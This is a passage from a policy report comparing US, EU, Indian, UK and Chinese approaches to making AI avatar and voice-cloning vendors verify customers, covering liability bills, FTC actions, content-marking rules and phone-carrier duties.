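| British vendor rents through a foreign reseller | Reseller verifies the vendor | No |
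| Group rents a server and runs an open-weight model | Cloud provider verifies the group | Yes |

In the last case, the proposal would cover something that vetting by avatar vendors cannot, but it would still miss a group that ran the model on its own computer or on a server in another country.

The proposal's definition of abuse would also exclude the newscasts. It defines "malicious cyber-enabled activities" as attempts to compromise computer systems or the information on them, and a fake news bulletin does neither. Yet the list of capabilities that could make an AI model reportable includes generating disinformation. A provider might therefore have to report a customer for training a model that could write propaganda, but not a customer that used somebody else's model to produce it.

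### Objections and replies

Commerce estimated that verifying a new customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39. It estimated that the whole rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million, depending mainly on whether the rule affected about 25 companies or more than 1,800. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud, data centre and web hosting companies, replied that banks spend $500 to $4,500 on each KYC review. That comparison probably exaggerates the cost, because the bank reviews take 31 to 210 days and so seem much more thorough than a check at sign-up. But for its upper estimate, Commerce assumed that no provider would open more than 1,000 affected accounts a year. A large provider could easily exceed that, so the upper estimate may be too low even if $39 is right.

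The coalition also argued that providers would have to check everyone, since they cannot identify foreigners without asking all customers where they are from. Commerce's explanation of the rule partly supports this, because Commerce expects providers to collect basic details from all prospective customers before exempting Americans from verification. The coalition thought the definition of infrastructure was vague enough to cover blog hosts. If the coalition is right, a court might also apply the definition to an avatar vendor, though Commerce never proposed that.

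Other objections concerned privacy and competition. In *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk*, the Consumer Choice Center warned of threats to personal data and online speech. The software industry association SIIA (2024) and other trade groups wrote that collecting the data could weaken foreign customers' trust in American providers. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon and Google, told Commerce that the rule could give foreign competitors an advantage. Commerce had already addressed some of these concerns by leaving out national identity numbers, limiting which employees could see the records and offering the exemption. It would not exempt small providers as a group, because attackers could then use them to reach the wider network.

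In the first round of comments, the International Center for Law & Economics noted that American constitutional law has long protected anonymous speech, but that courts cannot enforce the law against people they cannot find.

The most serious objection is that hackers would lie about their identities. The coalition cited a 2023 report in which a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications concluded that verifying foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse of American infrastructure. The committee consists largely of industry executives, but its conclusion deserves weight because Commerce had no figures for the benefits. Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, told The Record that cloud services were "the keys to the Kingdom" and that "we've just got to do something better". His argument is a good reason to act, but it doesn't show that identity checks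 would work.

Commerce's better argument is that providers would have records to give investigators. A hacker with a false passport must still pay and connect from somewhere, and under the proposal the provider would keep the payment and connection details. These would not always identify a person. The operators behind the International Burke Institute, for example, hid their location with VPNs. But the objection mostly concerns whether the checks would turn hackers away, and Commerce also wanted to make hackers easier to trace.

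Several critics preferred the exemption to the rule. SIIA recommended focusing on programmes to detect abuse, and the Institute for Security and Technology, in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), asked for clear minimum standards and a fair process before Commerce could revoke an exemption. Microsoft, which had promoted KYC for AI a year earlier, wanted narrower requirements. *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024) reports that the company asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective" data collection.

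### Where the proposal stands in late 2026

Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have finalized or withdrawn the proposal since. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not enacted, so cloud providers do not have to follow it.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. This removed the instructions behind both the training reports and the specific duties for foreign resellers. The basic duty to verify foreign customers came from Trump's own 2021 order, which he does not appear to have revoked. Commerce could therefore still finish that part, but has not done so in almost three years.

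Commerce has since imposed customer checks through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns them. It is meant to stop companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo from renting advanced chips that they are barred from buying.

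This rule would not catch the group in Moscow either. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence is required only when the computing supplied to such companies exceeds 12 million units on the government's scale of chip performance. That is roughly 2,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than a one-minute newscast needs.

### If the duty fell on the avatar vendor

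If Congress or Commerce gave Pellam the same duty, Pellam would have to identify who was behind the Moscow group's account before the group made its first video. It would collect the group's address, its payment details and the names of the people who controlled it, and keep these records for two years. Even if the group used a front company or a borrowed identity, investigators who traced the newscasts to Pellam would have a name to start from, which Graphika did not have for Wolf News.

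The reseller provisions would also close the gap Speechify leaves in vetting its business customers' users. Larkfield Audio, the imaginary business in that example, would have to verify its foreign users if it passed on access to cloned voices.

The duty would have done nothing about the Biden robocall, because Steve Kramer and Paul Carpenter were Americans, or about an American who clones a neighbour's voice to cheat the neighbour's grandmother. Limiting checks to foreigners makes sense for a rule about foreign hackers, but a rule about voice cloning would have to cover domestic customers too. The proposal would also miss many foreign vendors, because it applies only to providers that are American or located in the United States. Synthesia's British company could fall outside it even while selling to Americans.

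Cost would matter more to vendors than to cloud providers. Commerce estimated that a check would cost $39, which is more than a month of HeyGen's cheapest paid plan and more than six months of ElevenLabs' $6 plan. Automated checks would probably cost less, since Commerce was counting a manager's time, but free plans bring in no revenue to cover them. Vendors might respond by ending free plans or refusing foreign customers.

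To apply the cloud proposal to avatar and voice cloning vendors, lawmakers would need to define abuse to include fraud, impersonation and covert propaganda. Otherwise, vendors would be watching for attacks on computers. Lawmakers might also need a new law. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition doubts that the emergency powers behind the proposal allow Commerce to regulate dealings between Americans or the transmission of information. Both doubts would be stronger for a vendor that sells video and speech mostly to Americans.

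The exemption might suit vendors better than the main rule. A vendor that verified consent, screened scripts and monitored accounts could ask to be excused from collecting every customer's identity. That would reward vendors for the checks most likely to have stopped the Biden recording, and people who only want a training video would not have to send in a passport. But the vendor would have less information to give investigators when a script such as the one about Venezuelan beaches got through.

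## US liability proposals: the FTC impersonation rule and the NO FAKES Act

The cloud proposal would have specified what providers had to collect from each customer. A liability rule leaves that choice to the vendor and makes it pay if it chooses badly. Suppose one customer in 5,000 uses a cloned voice to steal $10,000, and a check costing $1 per customer would stop every thief. The average loss is $2 per customer, so the check is worth making. But the vendor pays only if somebody traces the voice to it and wins a case against it. If that happens for one theft in ten, the vendor expects to pay 20 cents per customer, so skipping the check saves it money. Adding a $50,000 penalty to the loss in each successful case would raise the expected cost to $1.20 per customer, which is more than the check costs.

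US regulators and lawmakers have proposed several liability rules that could apply to vendors. The proposals differ mainly in how much the vendor must know about the misuse, who can sue, and whether penalties apply.

### The FTC's 2024 proposal

In March 2024 the FTC issued a rule against impersonating governments and businesses. On the same day it proposed two additions (Federal Register, 2024). One would ban the impersonation of individuals. The other would make it unlawful to provide goods or services "with knowledge or reason to know" that somebody will use them for impersonation that the rule forbids. A firm has reason to know something when a sensible person would conclude it from the facts the firm holds, even if nobody at the firm did.

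The FTC's proposed definition of an individual included invented people, so its proposed impersonation ban would have covered romance scammers who used made-up faces as well as scammers who cloned a grandson's voice. From 2019 to 2023, Americans reported 152,696 cases of scammers impersonating relatives and friends, with losses of about $339 million, and 307,370 romance scams, with losses of nearly $5 billion. The FTC cited AI-generated deepfakes as one reason for acting, but these totals are not limited to scams that used AI.

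The FTC believed that supplying the tools of deception was already illegal under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. It wanted a rule because a 2021 Supreme Court decision had made it much harder to recover victims' money. Without a rule, the FTC must win a case before its own administrative judge, then start another in federal court and prove that the conduct was dishonest. A rule lets it go straight to federal court and seek refunds and civil penalties, even for a first offence. The FTC conceded that, according to research on deterrence, people respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the size of the punishment. This is a serious weakness for cloned voices, because victims can rarely trace a phone call.

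The knowledge test came out of comments on the FTC's 2022 draft, which had no such test. Businesses warned that the draft could punish any firm whose product a fraudster happened to use. A trademark law firm had already listed landlords, mail services and banks among the possible suppliers. USTelecom, a trade association for phone and broadband companies, asked for a test of knowledge or "reason to expect". NCTA, the cable industry's association, wanted the FTC to prove both actual knowledge and that the supplier had provided something deceptive. The 2024 wording was much closer to USTelecom's request.

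Supporters argued that American courts often cannot reach foreign fraudsters but can reach the American firms that sell them services. In *CFA Supports FTC Extension of Impersonation Rule*, the Consumer Federation of America says it joined other groups in backing the proposal and asking that it also cover companies that develop or deploy AI used in impersonation scams.

A December 2024 notice in the Federal Register (2024) sets out opponents' arguments. The Consumer Technology Association, TechNet and the software association SIIA argued that the provision would oblige companies to police the misuse of their products and would discourage useful products. The venture capital firm a16z, a large investor in generative AI, criticized the "reason to know" standard and disputed the FTC's statement that the amendments would create no compliance costs. Both a16z and SIIA supported the ban on impersonating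 individuals but opposed liability for suppliers.

The FTC was right that the provision's text did not require anyone to run checks or keep records. But the critics were right about the costs, because a vendor that could face penalties for misuse it should have noticed would have spent money on vetting its customers.

The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, raised a more fundamental objection, arguing that the means and instrumentalities doctrine applies only to a firm that passes on a false or misleading claim and that the FTC's evidence included no such firm. The FTC had relied on two descriptions of the doctrine from earlier cases. One covers passing on a misleading representation, and the other, which is broader, covers placing the means of fraud in someone else's hands. The broader description fits a voice vendor more easily. Arguably, a convincing copy of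 a person's voice made without permission is also a false representation in itself, like a counterfeit label.

In the December notice, the FTC decided not to proceed with the supplier provision "at this time", citing only further consideration. It limited its January 2025 hearing to the ban on impersonating individuals. That ban does not seem to have taken effect, since the rule's title still mentioned only government and businesses in September 2026. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* for August 2026 lists the rule among current rulemakings without details.

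On 24 September the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a different change to the rule. It is now considering new requirements for online platforms whose advertising systems help impersonation scams reach consumers (McDermott, 2026), rather than for the firms that supply the fake voices.

### Rytr and the older doctrine

Without the supplier provision, the FTC would have to bring a case against a vendor directly under Section 5. Its most recent explanation of when a supplier is liable comes from a case about written reviews.

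Rytr sells an AI writing service that could draft customer reviews and testimonials. In September 2024, the FTC accused it of supplying the means to deceive consumers and engaging in an unfair practice. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC said some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the "likely only use" of the tool was to produce fake reviews. Rytr settled, and the December 2024 order banned it from offering any service for writing reviews. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

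Ferguson then became chairman. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or drop those that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which a supplier can be liable, and explains why Rytr was in none of them:

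- **The supplier provides deceptive marketing material.** Rytr's customers might have written false reviews with its tool, but the complaint did not accuse Rytr of creating any itself.
- **The product is inherently deceptive.** Rytr's had an honest use, such as giving a customer a first draft of a real review to edit.
- **The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.** Rytr's records showed some users generating hundreds or thousands of reviews. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any false review, or even that anyone had published one.

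The "reason to know" test therefore survived, and commissioners who rejected the Rytr case accept it, but they apply it to the particular person the firm supplied. A vendor would probably be liable if it kept serving an account after being warned about it, but probably not if it knew only that some of its customers must be fraudsters.

Ferguson argued in his dissent that the case against Rytr would equally condemn the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones. The comparison is weaker for hosted services such as ElevenLabs and Synthesia, because they receive every script and a pencil maker never sees what its customers write. Rytr also saw its customers' requests, and the FTC still found its records insufficient. But an invented restaurant review can look exactly like an honest one, while a script in which a cloned voice asks a grandmother for bail money has few innocent explanations, so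 a record of it might give a vendor reason to know of the fraud.

The FTC also rejected the charge of unfairness. The complaint against Rytr had not shown that its tool injured anyone, and the FTC counted the benefits of new tools in Rytr's favour, even though almost all tools have illegal uses. This weakens the Speechify complaint's charge that sign-up without an identity check is unfair, because the complaint does not trace any actual fraud to Speechify. The other charge, that Speechify misled users by asking them to read a script it did not check, is stronger. When the FTC dropped the Rytr order, it said it would keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. State attorneys general, who also received the Speechify complaint, enforce their own consumer laws and do not have to follow the FTC's reasoning.

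### The NO FAKES Act

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), short for Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe, would give everyone a property right in digital copies of their voice and appearance. Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn introduced the current version on 20 May 2026. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June and sent an amended text to the full Senate six days later. At that point it was still a bill that needed votes in both chambers, although some websites describe it as law. Despite the unanimous vote, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised concerns about free speech, and Alex Padilla raised concerns about the duties on platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

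The bill creates two kinds of liability. The first is for making an unauthorised replica available to the public. The second is for offering a tool, but only if the tool meets at least one of three tests:

1. Its maker designed it primarily to produce replicas of one or more "specifically identified" individuals without authorisation.
2. It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that.
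3. Its maker markets it for that purpose, or knowingly works with somebody who does.

Congress used almost the same three tests in 1998 for devices that break copy protection. A website that sold an unauthorised Taylor Swift voice would probably meet them. A service that clones any recording a customer uploads probably would not, because its maker has no particular person in mind and many of its customers clone their own voices or have permission.

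Under the safe harbour, a vendor whose tool meets none of the three tests is not liable, directly or indirectly, for replicas that customers publish with it, even if the vendor knows what a customer is doing. The safe harbour covers only the supply of the tool, so a vendor that also showed the finished video on its own public web page could still face a claim for showing it.

Even a vendor whose tool meets one of the tests is liable only if it has actual knowledge or "willfully" avoids that knowledge. Willful avoidance means suspecting the truth and choosing not to look, which is much harder to prove than that the vendor had reason to know. Vendors that look get some protection, because voluntarily using a tool to remove content does not by itself count as knowledge of a violation.

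The NO FAKES Act would neither require nor reward identity checks. A person whose voice has been copied could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering an "online service" to identify the violator, but the service would have to hand over only the information it has, which might be just an email address. The subpoena may not apply to the vendor, because the bill's definition of an online service mainly covers sites where users post material and includes other services only if they register an agent with the Copyright Office. A vendor that registered would gain protection as long as it removed material after a notice and had a policy of closing repeat violators' accounts. The bill does not specify how a vendor should recognise a violator who comes back under another name.

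The bill does more about consent. A licence to copy a living person would have to be written and signed, last no more than ten years and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. Speechify's one-time phrase might not be enough, because it records that a speaker took part in the cloning but not how the customer planned to use the voice. An actor in Dan Dewhirst's position could insist on a description that excluded politics, though the bill would not apply to licences signed before it became law.

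The NO FAKES Act would let the copied person sue, along with anyone who had licensed or inherited the rights to that person's voice or appearance, a parent of a copied child, and a record company with exclusive rights to an artist. A grandmother who lost her savings to a clone of her grandson's voice could not sue. Her grandson might struggle to sue too, because the first kind of liability covers making a replica public, and a call to one person probably does not count. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) quotes Senator Marsha Blackburn as saying that AI should not give scammers "a free pass". The bill would deny them one for fake celebrity advertisements, but would do much less about ordinary family emergency scam calls.

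The damages under the NO FAKES Act would not worry a large vendor. A company that is not an online service would owe the greater of $25,000 per offending product or the victim's actual losses plus the company's profits from the misuse. Courts could add punitive damages for wilful violations. Disclosing that the voice was artificial would not be a defence.

### Two bills about fraud

Two other bills target fraud rather than protect the copied person's rights. The *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act*, which Senators Amy Klobuchar and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in December 2025, would ban copying anyone's image or voice with intent to defraud. It would also ban giving "substantial assistance" to someone the helper knows or "should reasonably know" is doing this. The FTC could treat the helper as having broken one of its rules, which could lead to civil penalties.

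The FTC explained in 2024 that it could not write a rule like this on its own. Its telemarketing rule covers firms that assist and facilitate fraud because Congress specifically authorised that, but the laws behind the impersonation rule give it no such authority. The bill would do by statute what the supplier provision attempted with an older doctrine.

The difference between "reason to know" and "should know" could matter a great deal for vetting. American lawyers traditionally say a person has "reason to know" something when the facts they already have point to it, with no duty to look for more. "Should know" can imply a duty to make reasonable enquiries. Courts do not always distinguish the two, but a victim could argue under the Senate bill that a vendor should have asked who its customer was. Under the FTC's wording, the vendor could answer that it had no facts that pointed to fraud.

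Senators Lisa Blunt Rochester and Tim Sheehy introduced the AI Fraud Accountability Act on 4 March 2026. It would create a new offence of using a highly realistic digital impersonation to pose as a real or imaginary person with intent to defraud (*Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act*, Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, 2026). The bill text from the U.S. Congress extends the offence to acts committed abroad. A vendor that only sold the fraudster a subscription would lack the necessary intent. Prosecutors would still need to identify the fraudster, and the vendor's records might be the only way to do so.

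Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) also describes a bill that would require procedures for verifying advertisers' identities. Neither the NO FAKES Act nor the impersonation section of the Scam Prevention Act contains an equivalent duty for vendors.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee already holds some toolmakers liable under its ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security), which took effect in July 2024. The act added voices to the state's protection of names and likenesses. It also allows lawsuits against anyone who makes available a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation.

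The reach of this liability depends on how a court describes the purpose of a cloning service. A plaintiff would argue that the service's main function is to copy people's voices with or without their consent. The vendor would reply that it built the service for authorised copies and that its terms forbid any others. Asking customers to tick a box confirming consent would do little to support that reply. A vendor that made every speaker read out a new phrase could show that it had designed the product to refuse unauthorised copies. The law therefore gives vendors a reason to verify the speaker's consent, but hardly any reason to verify the customer's identity.

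The NO FAKES Act would leave Tennessee's law in force, because it preserves state claims that existed on 2 January 2025, including claims against toolmakers. It would displace many newer state claims over voices and likenesses, but only where the replica appears in an expressive work such as a song or film, so a state could probably still pass a law about cloned voices in scam calls.

### Is a cloned voice the customer's speech?

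A vendor facing any of these claims would probably also invoke Section 230, which protects websites from liability for other people's posts. It does not cover information that the service helped create, and lawyers disagree about whether a cloned voice falls into that category.

The vendor's argument is that the customer picks the words and supplies the voice to be copied, while the software only turns text into sound, as a word processor turns keystrokes into print. On this view, a lawsuit over a fake call for bail money is about something the customer said.

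The opposing argument is that the vendor produced the part of the message that deceives the listener. The customer had only a clip from a wedding video and a typed sentence. The vendor's model used them to make a recording of the grandson asking for bail, and the listener believes it because of the voice.

A 2008 appeals court decision about Roommates.com, a roommate-finding website, offers a basis for treating a customer's script and the cloned voice separately. The site lost its Section 230 protection for questions about sex and family status that it required users to answer, because it had contributed materially to the alleged discrimination. It kept its protection for an open text box in which users wrote whatever they liked. A script resembles the open box, while the cloned voice looks more like the required questions. A vendor could respond that its cloning tool is neutral and that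 the customer alone decides to use it on someone who has not agreed.

By this reasoning, Section 230 would best protect a vendor when the harm comes from the words, as with Wolf News, though Synthesia supplied the presenters' faces even in that case. Protection would be weakest for a voice that a vendor invents and advertises as "flirty", because the customer supplies no part of its sound.

Plaintiffs can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over the design of the product. In 2021 the same appeals court let parents sue Snap over a feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car crash. Section 230 did not apply because the parents were accusing Snap of careless design, not of publishing somebody's message. A plaintiff could similarly argue that a vendor should have designed its product to check a speaker's consent before making a clone.

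TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, asked the FTC in 2024 to settle whether the supplier provision would apply to AI tools covered by Section 230. The FTC dropped the provision without answering. The NO FAKES Act avoids this question because its text classifies it as intellectual property law, which Section 230 does not limit. The Scam Prevention Act would amend Section 230, but only to exempt the telemarketing law and its rules from it. A vendor accused under the bill's main ban of assisting an impersonator could still raise Section 230 as a defence.

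### One vendor under each standard

Suppose Pellam Video, the imaginary American vendor, starts selling voice clones and only requires new customers to give an email address and tick a box. A customer clones the voice of a young man called Owen from a wedding video and uses it to generate a plea for bail money, and Owen's grandmother sends $5,000. A month later, the police find the audio on a suspect's computer and tell Pellam which account made it, and the suspect's partners are still using that account.

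Leaving Section 230 aside, the likely results are these:

| Standard | Before the warning | If Pellam keeps the account open afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5, as the FTC read it in the Rytr case | Probably not liable | Probably liable, but no civil penalty for a first offence |
| FTC supplier provision, dropped in 2024 | Arguable, because Pellam held the script | Liable, with civil penalties |
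| AI Scam Prevention Act, a bill | Arguable, and easier to prove if Pellam had a duty to ask questions | Liable, with civil penalties |
| NO FAKES Act, a bill | Not liable | Not liable for supplying the tool |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act, a bill | Not liable without intent to defraud | Not liable without intent to defraud |
| ELVIS Act, in force in Tennessee | Depends on the tool's primary purpose | Depends on the tool's primary purpose |

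Asking only for an email address does not violate any of these standards. It would count against Pellam mainly under the Scam Prevention Act, because Owen's family could persuade the FTC that a reasonable vendor would have asked for more. Under the others, the warning or the tool's purpose matters far more than the sign-up form.

Pellam would close this account after the warning, because keeping it open would be foolish. The partners could then register again with a new email address, and Pellam would be back in the first column, with no knowledge of who they were. A competitor that verified identities would recognise them and, if it let them in anyway, would have reason to know what they were likely to do. Liability that depends on knowledge can therefore be harsher on the vendor that keeps better records.

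Script screening creates a similar problem. If a vendor's staff read a suspicious script and wrongly approve it, their review gives a plaintiff evidence that would not exist against a vendor with no reviewers. Because a vendor still possesses the scripts it doesn't read, the "reason to know" test reduces this difference but does not remove it.

Lawmakers could reverse the incentive by presuming that a vendor had no reason to know of a fraud if it had verified the customer's identity and the speaker's consent and had acted promptly on warnings. The Commerce Department's cloud proposal similarly offered an exemption to providers with approved anti-abuse programmes. The presumption would have to exclude vendors that ignored plain evidence of fraud. Otherwise, a vendor could collect a passport scan and then stop monitoring the account.

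## Labels, platforms and phone companies: the main alternatives to customer vetting

Outside China, lawmakers have mostly left vendors free to decide whom to serve. They have instead asked generation providers to mark what they produce, and platforms and phone companies to check or remove what they carry. Some of these duties include identity checks on people who sell goods, buy advertisements or place calls, but not on people who make synthetic video.

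### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a system that generates sound, images, video or text to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The deployer, meaning whoever uses the system, must tell the audience when the result is a deepfake. Synthesia, for example, has to put a hidden mark in the file, and a customer who makes a fake newscast has to disclose that it is fake. People who use a system for purely personal purposes don't have to disclose anything.

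The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, so the grace period for existing avatar and voice services has only just ended. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's summary defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Wolf News anchors resembled real actors, but a presenter that a customer designs from scratch resembles nobody, so the customer's duty to disclose might depend on what else the video shows. The vendor has to mark the file whether or not the customer has to disclose.

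The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out technical measures for meeting the marking duty. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to convince national authorities that its own method is good enough. Signatories normally mark audio and video in two ways: with digitally signed metadata recording that AI made the content, and with a watermark in the sound or picture that should survive when a platform strips the metadata. They also provide a free detection tool, which must be open to the public if the public may come across the content. Microsoft has signed, although according to its documents only approved users can check its watermarks.

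The marks should also survive compression and being re-recorded from a loudspeaker, as far as is technically feasible. This is the code's most useful provision against phone fraud, because ElevenLabs' classifier had failed on a recording of the Biden robocall. But even a detector that worked on re-recorded audio would need a recording of the call and someone who thought to check it. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also connect their detectors or add a readable signpost to their files, so that fact-checkers don't have to try every vendor's tool on an unknown clip.

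The code does almost nothing to identify customers. Signatories do not have to name themselves in the mark, though the code encourages them to record the company, the system and the time. They are supposed to leave out privacy-sensitive information, and they have no general commitment to keep prompts. If a vendor logs its output to recognise it later, customers must have control over what it logs and for how long. These terms protect both journalists and propagandists who hide behind an avatar from the exposure that China's rules would bring.

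On 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories for the providers' half of the code. They included Synthesia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Resemble AI, but not ElevenLabs, HeyGen or Speechify. Signing is voluntary, and ElevenLabs already adds signed metadata and runs a public classifier. Synthesia had signed but was not fully ready. It said that viewers could see its provenance credentials in its own video player, and that downloaded files would carry them later in the year. Wolf News reached its viewers as uploaded files, not through Synthesia's player.

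Article 50 also applies to foreign vendors if people use their output in the EU. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not trigger the duty on its own. A vendor that sells only to Americans would probably not be covered merely because a Russian network reposted one of its videos in Germany.

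### India and the UK

India amended its internet rules on 10 February 2026, effective ten days later. According to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026), the changes formally bring AI-generated content under the rules for intermediaries, the Indian term for online services that handle other people's information. The rules require labels on synthetic content and an identifier for the computer system that produced it. They apply to platforms that spread such content and to services that help people create it, including avatar and voice vendors.

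India's amended IT Rules also cover disclosure of users' identities. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* explains that a generation service must warn users that it may disclose their identity if they make unlawful synthetic content. The Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update IT Rules Amendment* (2026) lists disclosure to a victim or their representative among the actions a service must take when it learns of a violation, even without a complaint. However, the official answers reproduced in *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, on the information portal Vikaspedia, limit disclosure to cases where other law requires it, with due process.

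This is closer to customer vetting than anything in the EU's marking rules, but it appears to require vendors to disclose customer information without requiring them to collect it. A vendor that asks only for an email address can hand over nothing else, as under the subpoenas in the NO FAKES Act. The rule may therefore mostly affect vendors that know their customers well. The warning could still deter a person who signed up under their own name, such as an employee who wants to humiliate a manager. It could also deter a satirist, because a politician can be a victim too, and the satirist can't be sure how a court will treat the request.

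The removal rules suit platforms better than vendors. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) describes a three-hour deadline for removing flagged unlawful content. The largest platforms must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and check the answer. A three-hour deadline can help while a video is still spreading, but a vendor can't remove a file that its customer has already downloaded. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) shows that in August the government was still presenting the shorter deadlines as a main part of its response.

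The UK hasn't settled on a duty. CMS's *When AI steals your voice, UK law is silent* (2026) explains that people there have no general right to their own voice or image, so they have to rely on copyright, data protection, trade marks or passing off (a claim that somebody is trading on another person's reputation). Passing off claims are expensive and probably work only for the very famous. By mid-July 2026 the government had announced a consultation on digital replicas for that summer, but no legislation. A new right would give people who are copied somebody to sue, and if it also covered those who supply the tools, vendors would have a reason to check consent. It would not by itself require anyone to identify customers.

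### Checks on sellers and advertisers

The EU does make one kind of online business identify its customers. Article 30 of the Digital Services Act applies to marketplaces, meaning platforms where consumers can buy from traders. Before a trader starts selling, the marketplace must obtain:

- a name, address, telephone number and email address
- a copy of an identity document, or an electronic identification
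- payment account details, and a trade register number if there is one
- a promise to offer only products and services that comply with EU law

The marketplace must make its best efforts to check a trader's details, suspend a trader who won't correct them, and keep the details until six months after the relationship ends. Buyers see the trader's name and contact details but not the identity document. Small marketplaces are exempt.

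An avatar vendor could adopt this list almost unchanged, and would then know more about its customers than Synthesia, ElevenLabs or Speechify appears to know now. But an avatar vendor is not a marketplace, and the duty covers only sales made through one. It would apply to someone who used an invented doctor to sell slimming pills through a social network's own shop, but not to the Wolf News videos, which sold nothing, or to an avatar that sent viewers to an outside website.

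The SCAM Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make online platforms verify who their advertisers are. Under such a rule, TikTok would have had a name for whoever paid for House of News's advertisements on the platform. Celebrity investment scams also depend on paid advertising.

Advertising is a sensible place for an identity check. Every advertisement has a payer, the platform earns enough from the sale to cover the cost, and ordinary users can still post anonymously. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to publish an archive of advertisements that includes who paid for them, but the archive is less useful if the payer gave a false name. Advertiser checks would have missed all scam calls and the campaigns that relied on free accounts, such as Operation Undercut.

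### Removing and labelling posts

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US law, has required platforms to run a removal service since 19 May 2026. When a person reports an intimate image of themselves, real or AI-made, that somebody published without their consent, the platform must take it down within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The person has to sign the request and give contact details, but the platform doesn't have to identify the uploader.

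The law covers only intimate images, so it would not have helped the school principal whose voice was cloned. Because it protects platforms that remove too much in good faith, while the FTC can penalise them for removing too little, a cautious platform will tend to remove lawful images when a request is doubtful. India's three-hour limit creates the same pressure over a much wider range of content, including political satire.

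California's AB 853, passed in October 2025, extends the state's rules on marking AI-generated media from vendors to the platforms where those marks are lost. The earlier law it amended requires generation providers with more than a million monthly users to embed the company's name, the system, the time and a unique identifier in images, video and audio. They must also offer a free detection tool, which is why Speechify opened its watermark checker. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users will have to look for this data, show it to users and stop knowingly removing it.

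In principle, the identifier could lead an investigator from a clip to a vendor's customer record, but the law doesn't require the vendor to keep that record or check the customer's name. The identifier is also of limited help with edited content, because a platform has nothing to display if the makers removed the data before uploading. Wu and colleagues add that a valid credential can document how somebody produced a file but not whether the event in it happened. If a human actor had read the Wolf News script, the file would have carried no AI mark but shown the same false newsroom.

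### Phone companies

Phone companies are the only group of carriers with a general duty to know their customers. FCC rules require companies that put calls onto the American network to take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop new and renewing customers from placing illegal calls, which includes knowing who they are. The rules let each company decide how to do this, and the detailed list of documents that Lingo Telecom must collect comes from its settlement. Phone companies must also register their plans for preventing illegal robocalls, refuse traffic from companies that haven't registered, and answer traceback requests within 24 hours.

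Phone companies' duty to answer investigators is probably as valuable as their duty to know their customers, because it lets investigators trace a call from company to company, as they did in New Hampshire. Synthetic media has no equivalent. If ElevenLabs sells access to a business that resells it to another, nobody has to record those sales or answer an investigator within a day.

A phone company can detect mass calling, such as 9,581 calls in one evening, more easily than a single scam call to a grandmother. It can't listen to conversations to check whether a voice is real, and it doesn't carry WhatsApp calls. A fraudster abroad can also use a foreign phone company that has no duties under American law, although the American company that receives the call must still help trace it.

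### The duties compared

| Duty | Who bears it | What it reveals | When it acts | What it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor KYC | Vendor | Customer's identity and payment details | Before generation | What happens to the file; open-weight models | In force in China |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Generation provider; user, for deepfakes | That content is synthetic, perhaps also the vendor | At generation, but only useful once somebody checks | Customer's identity; removed marks | In force since August 2026 |
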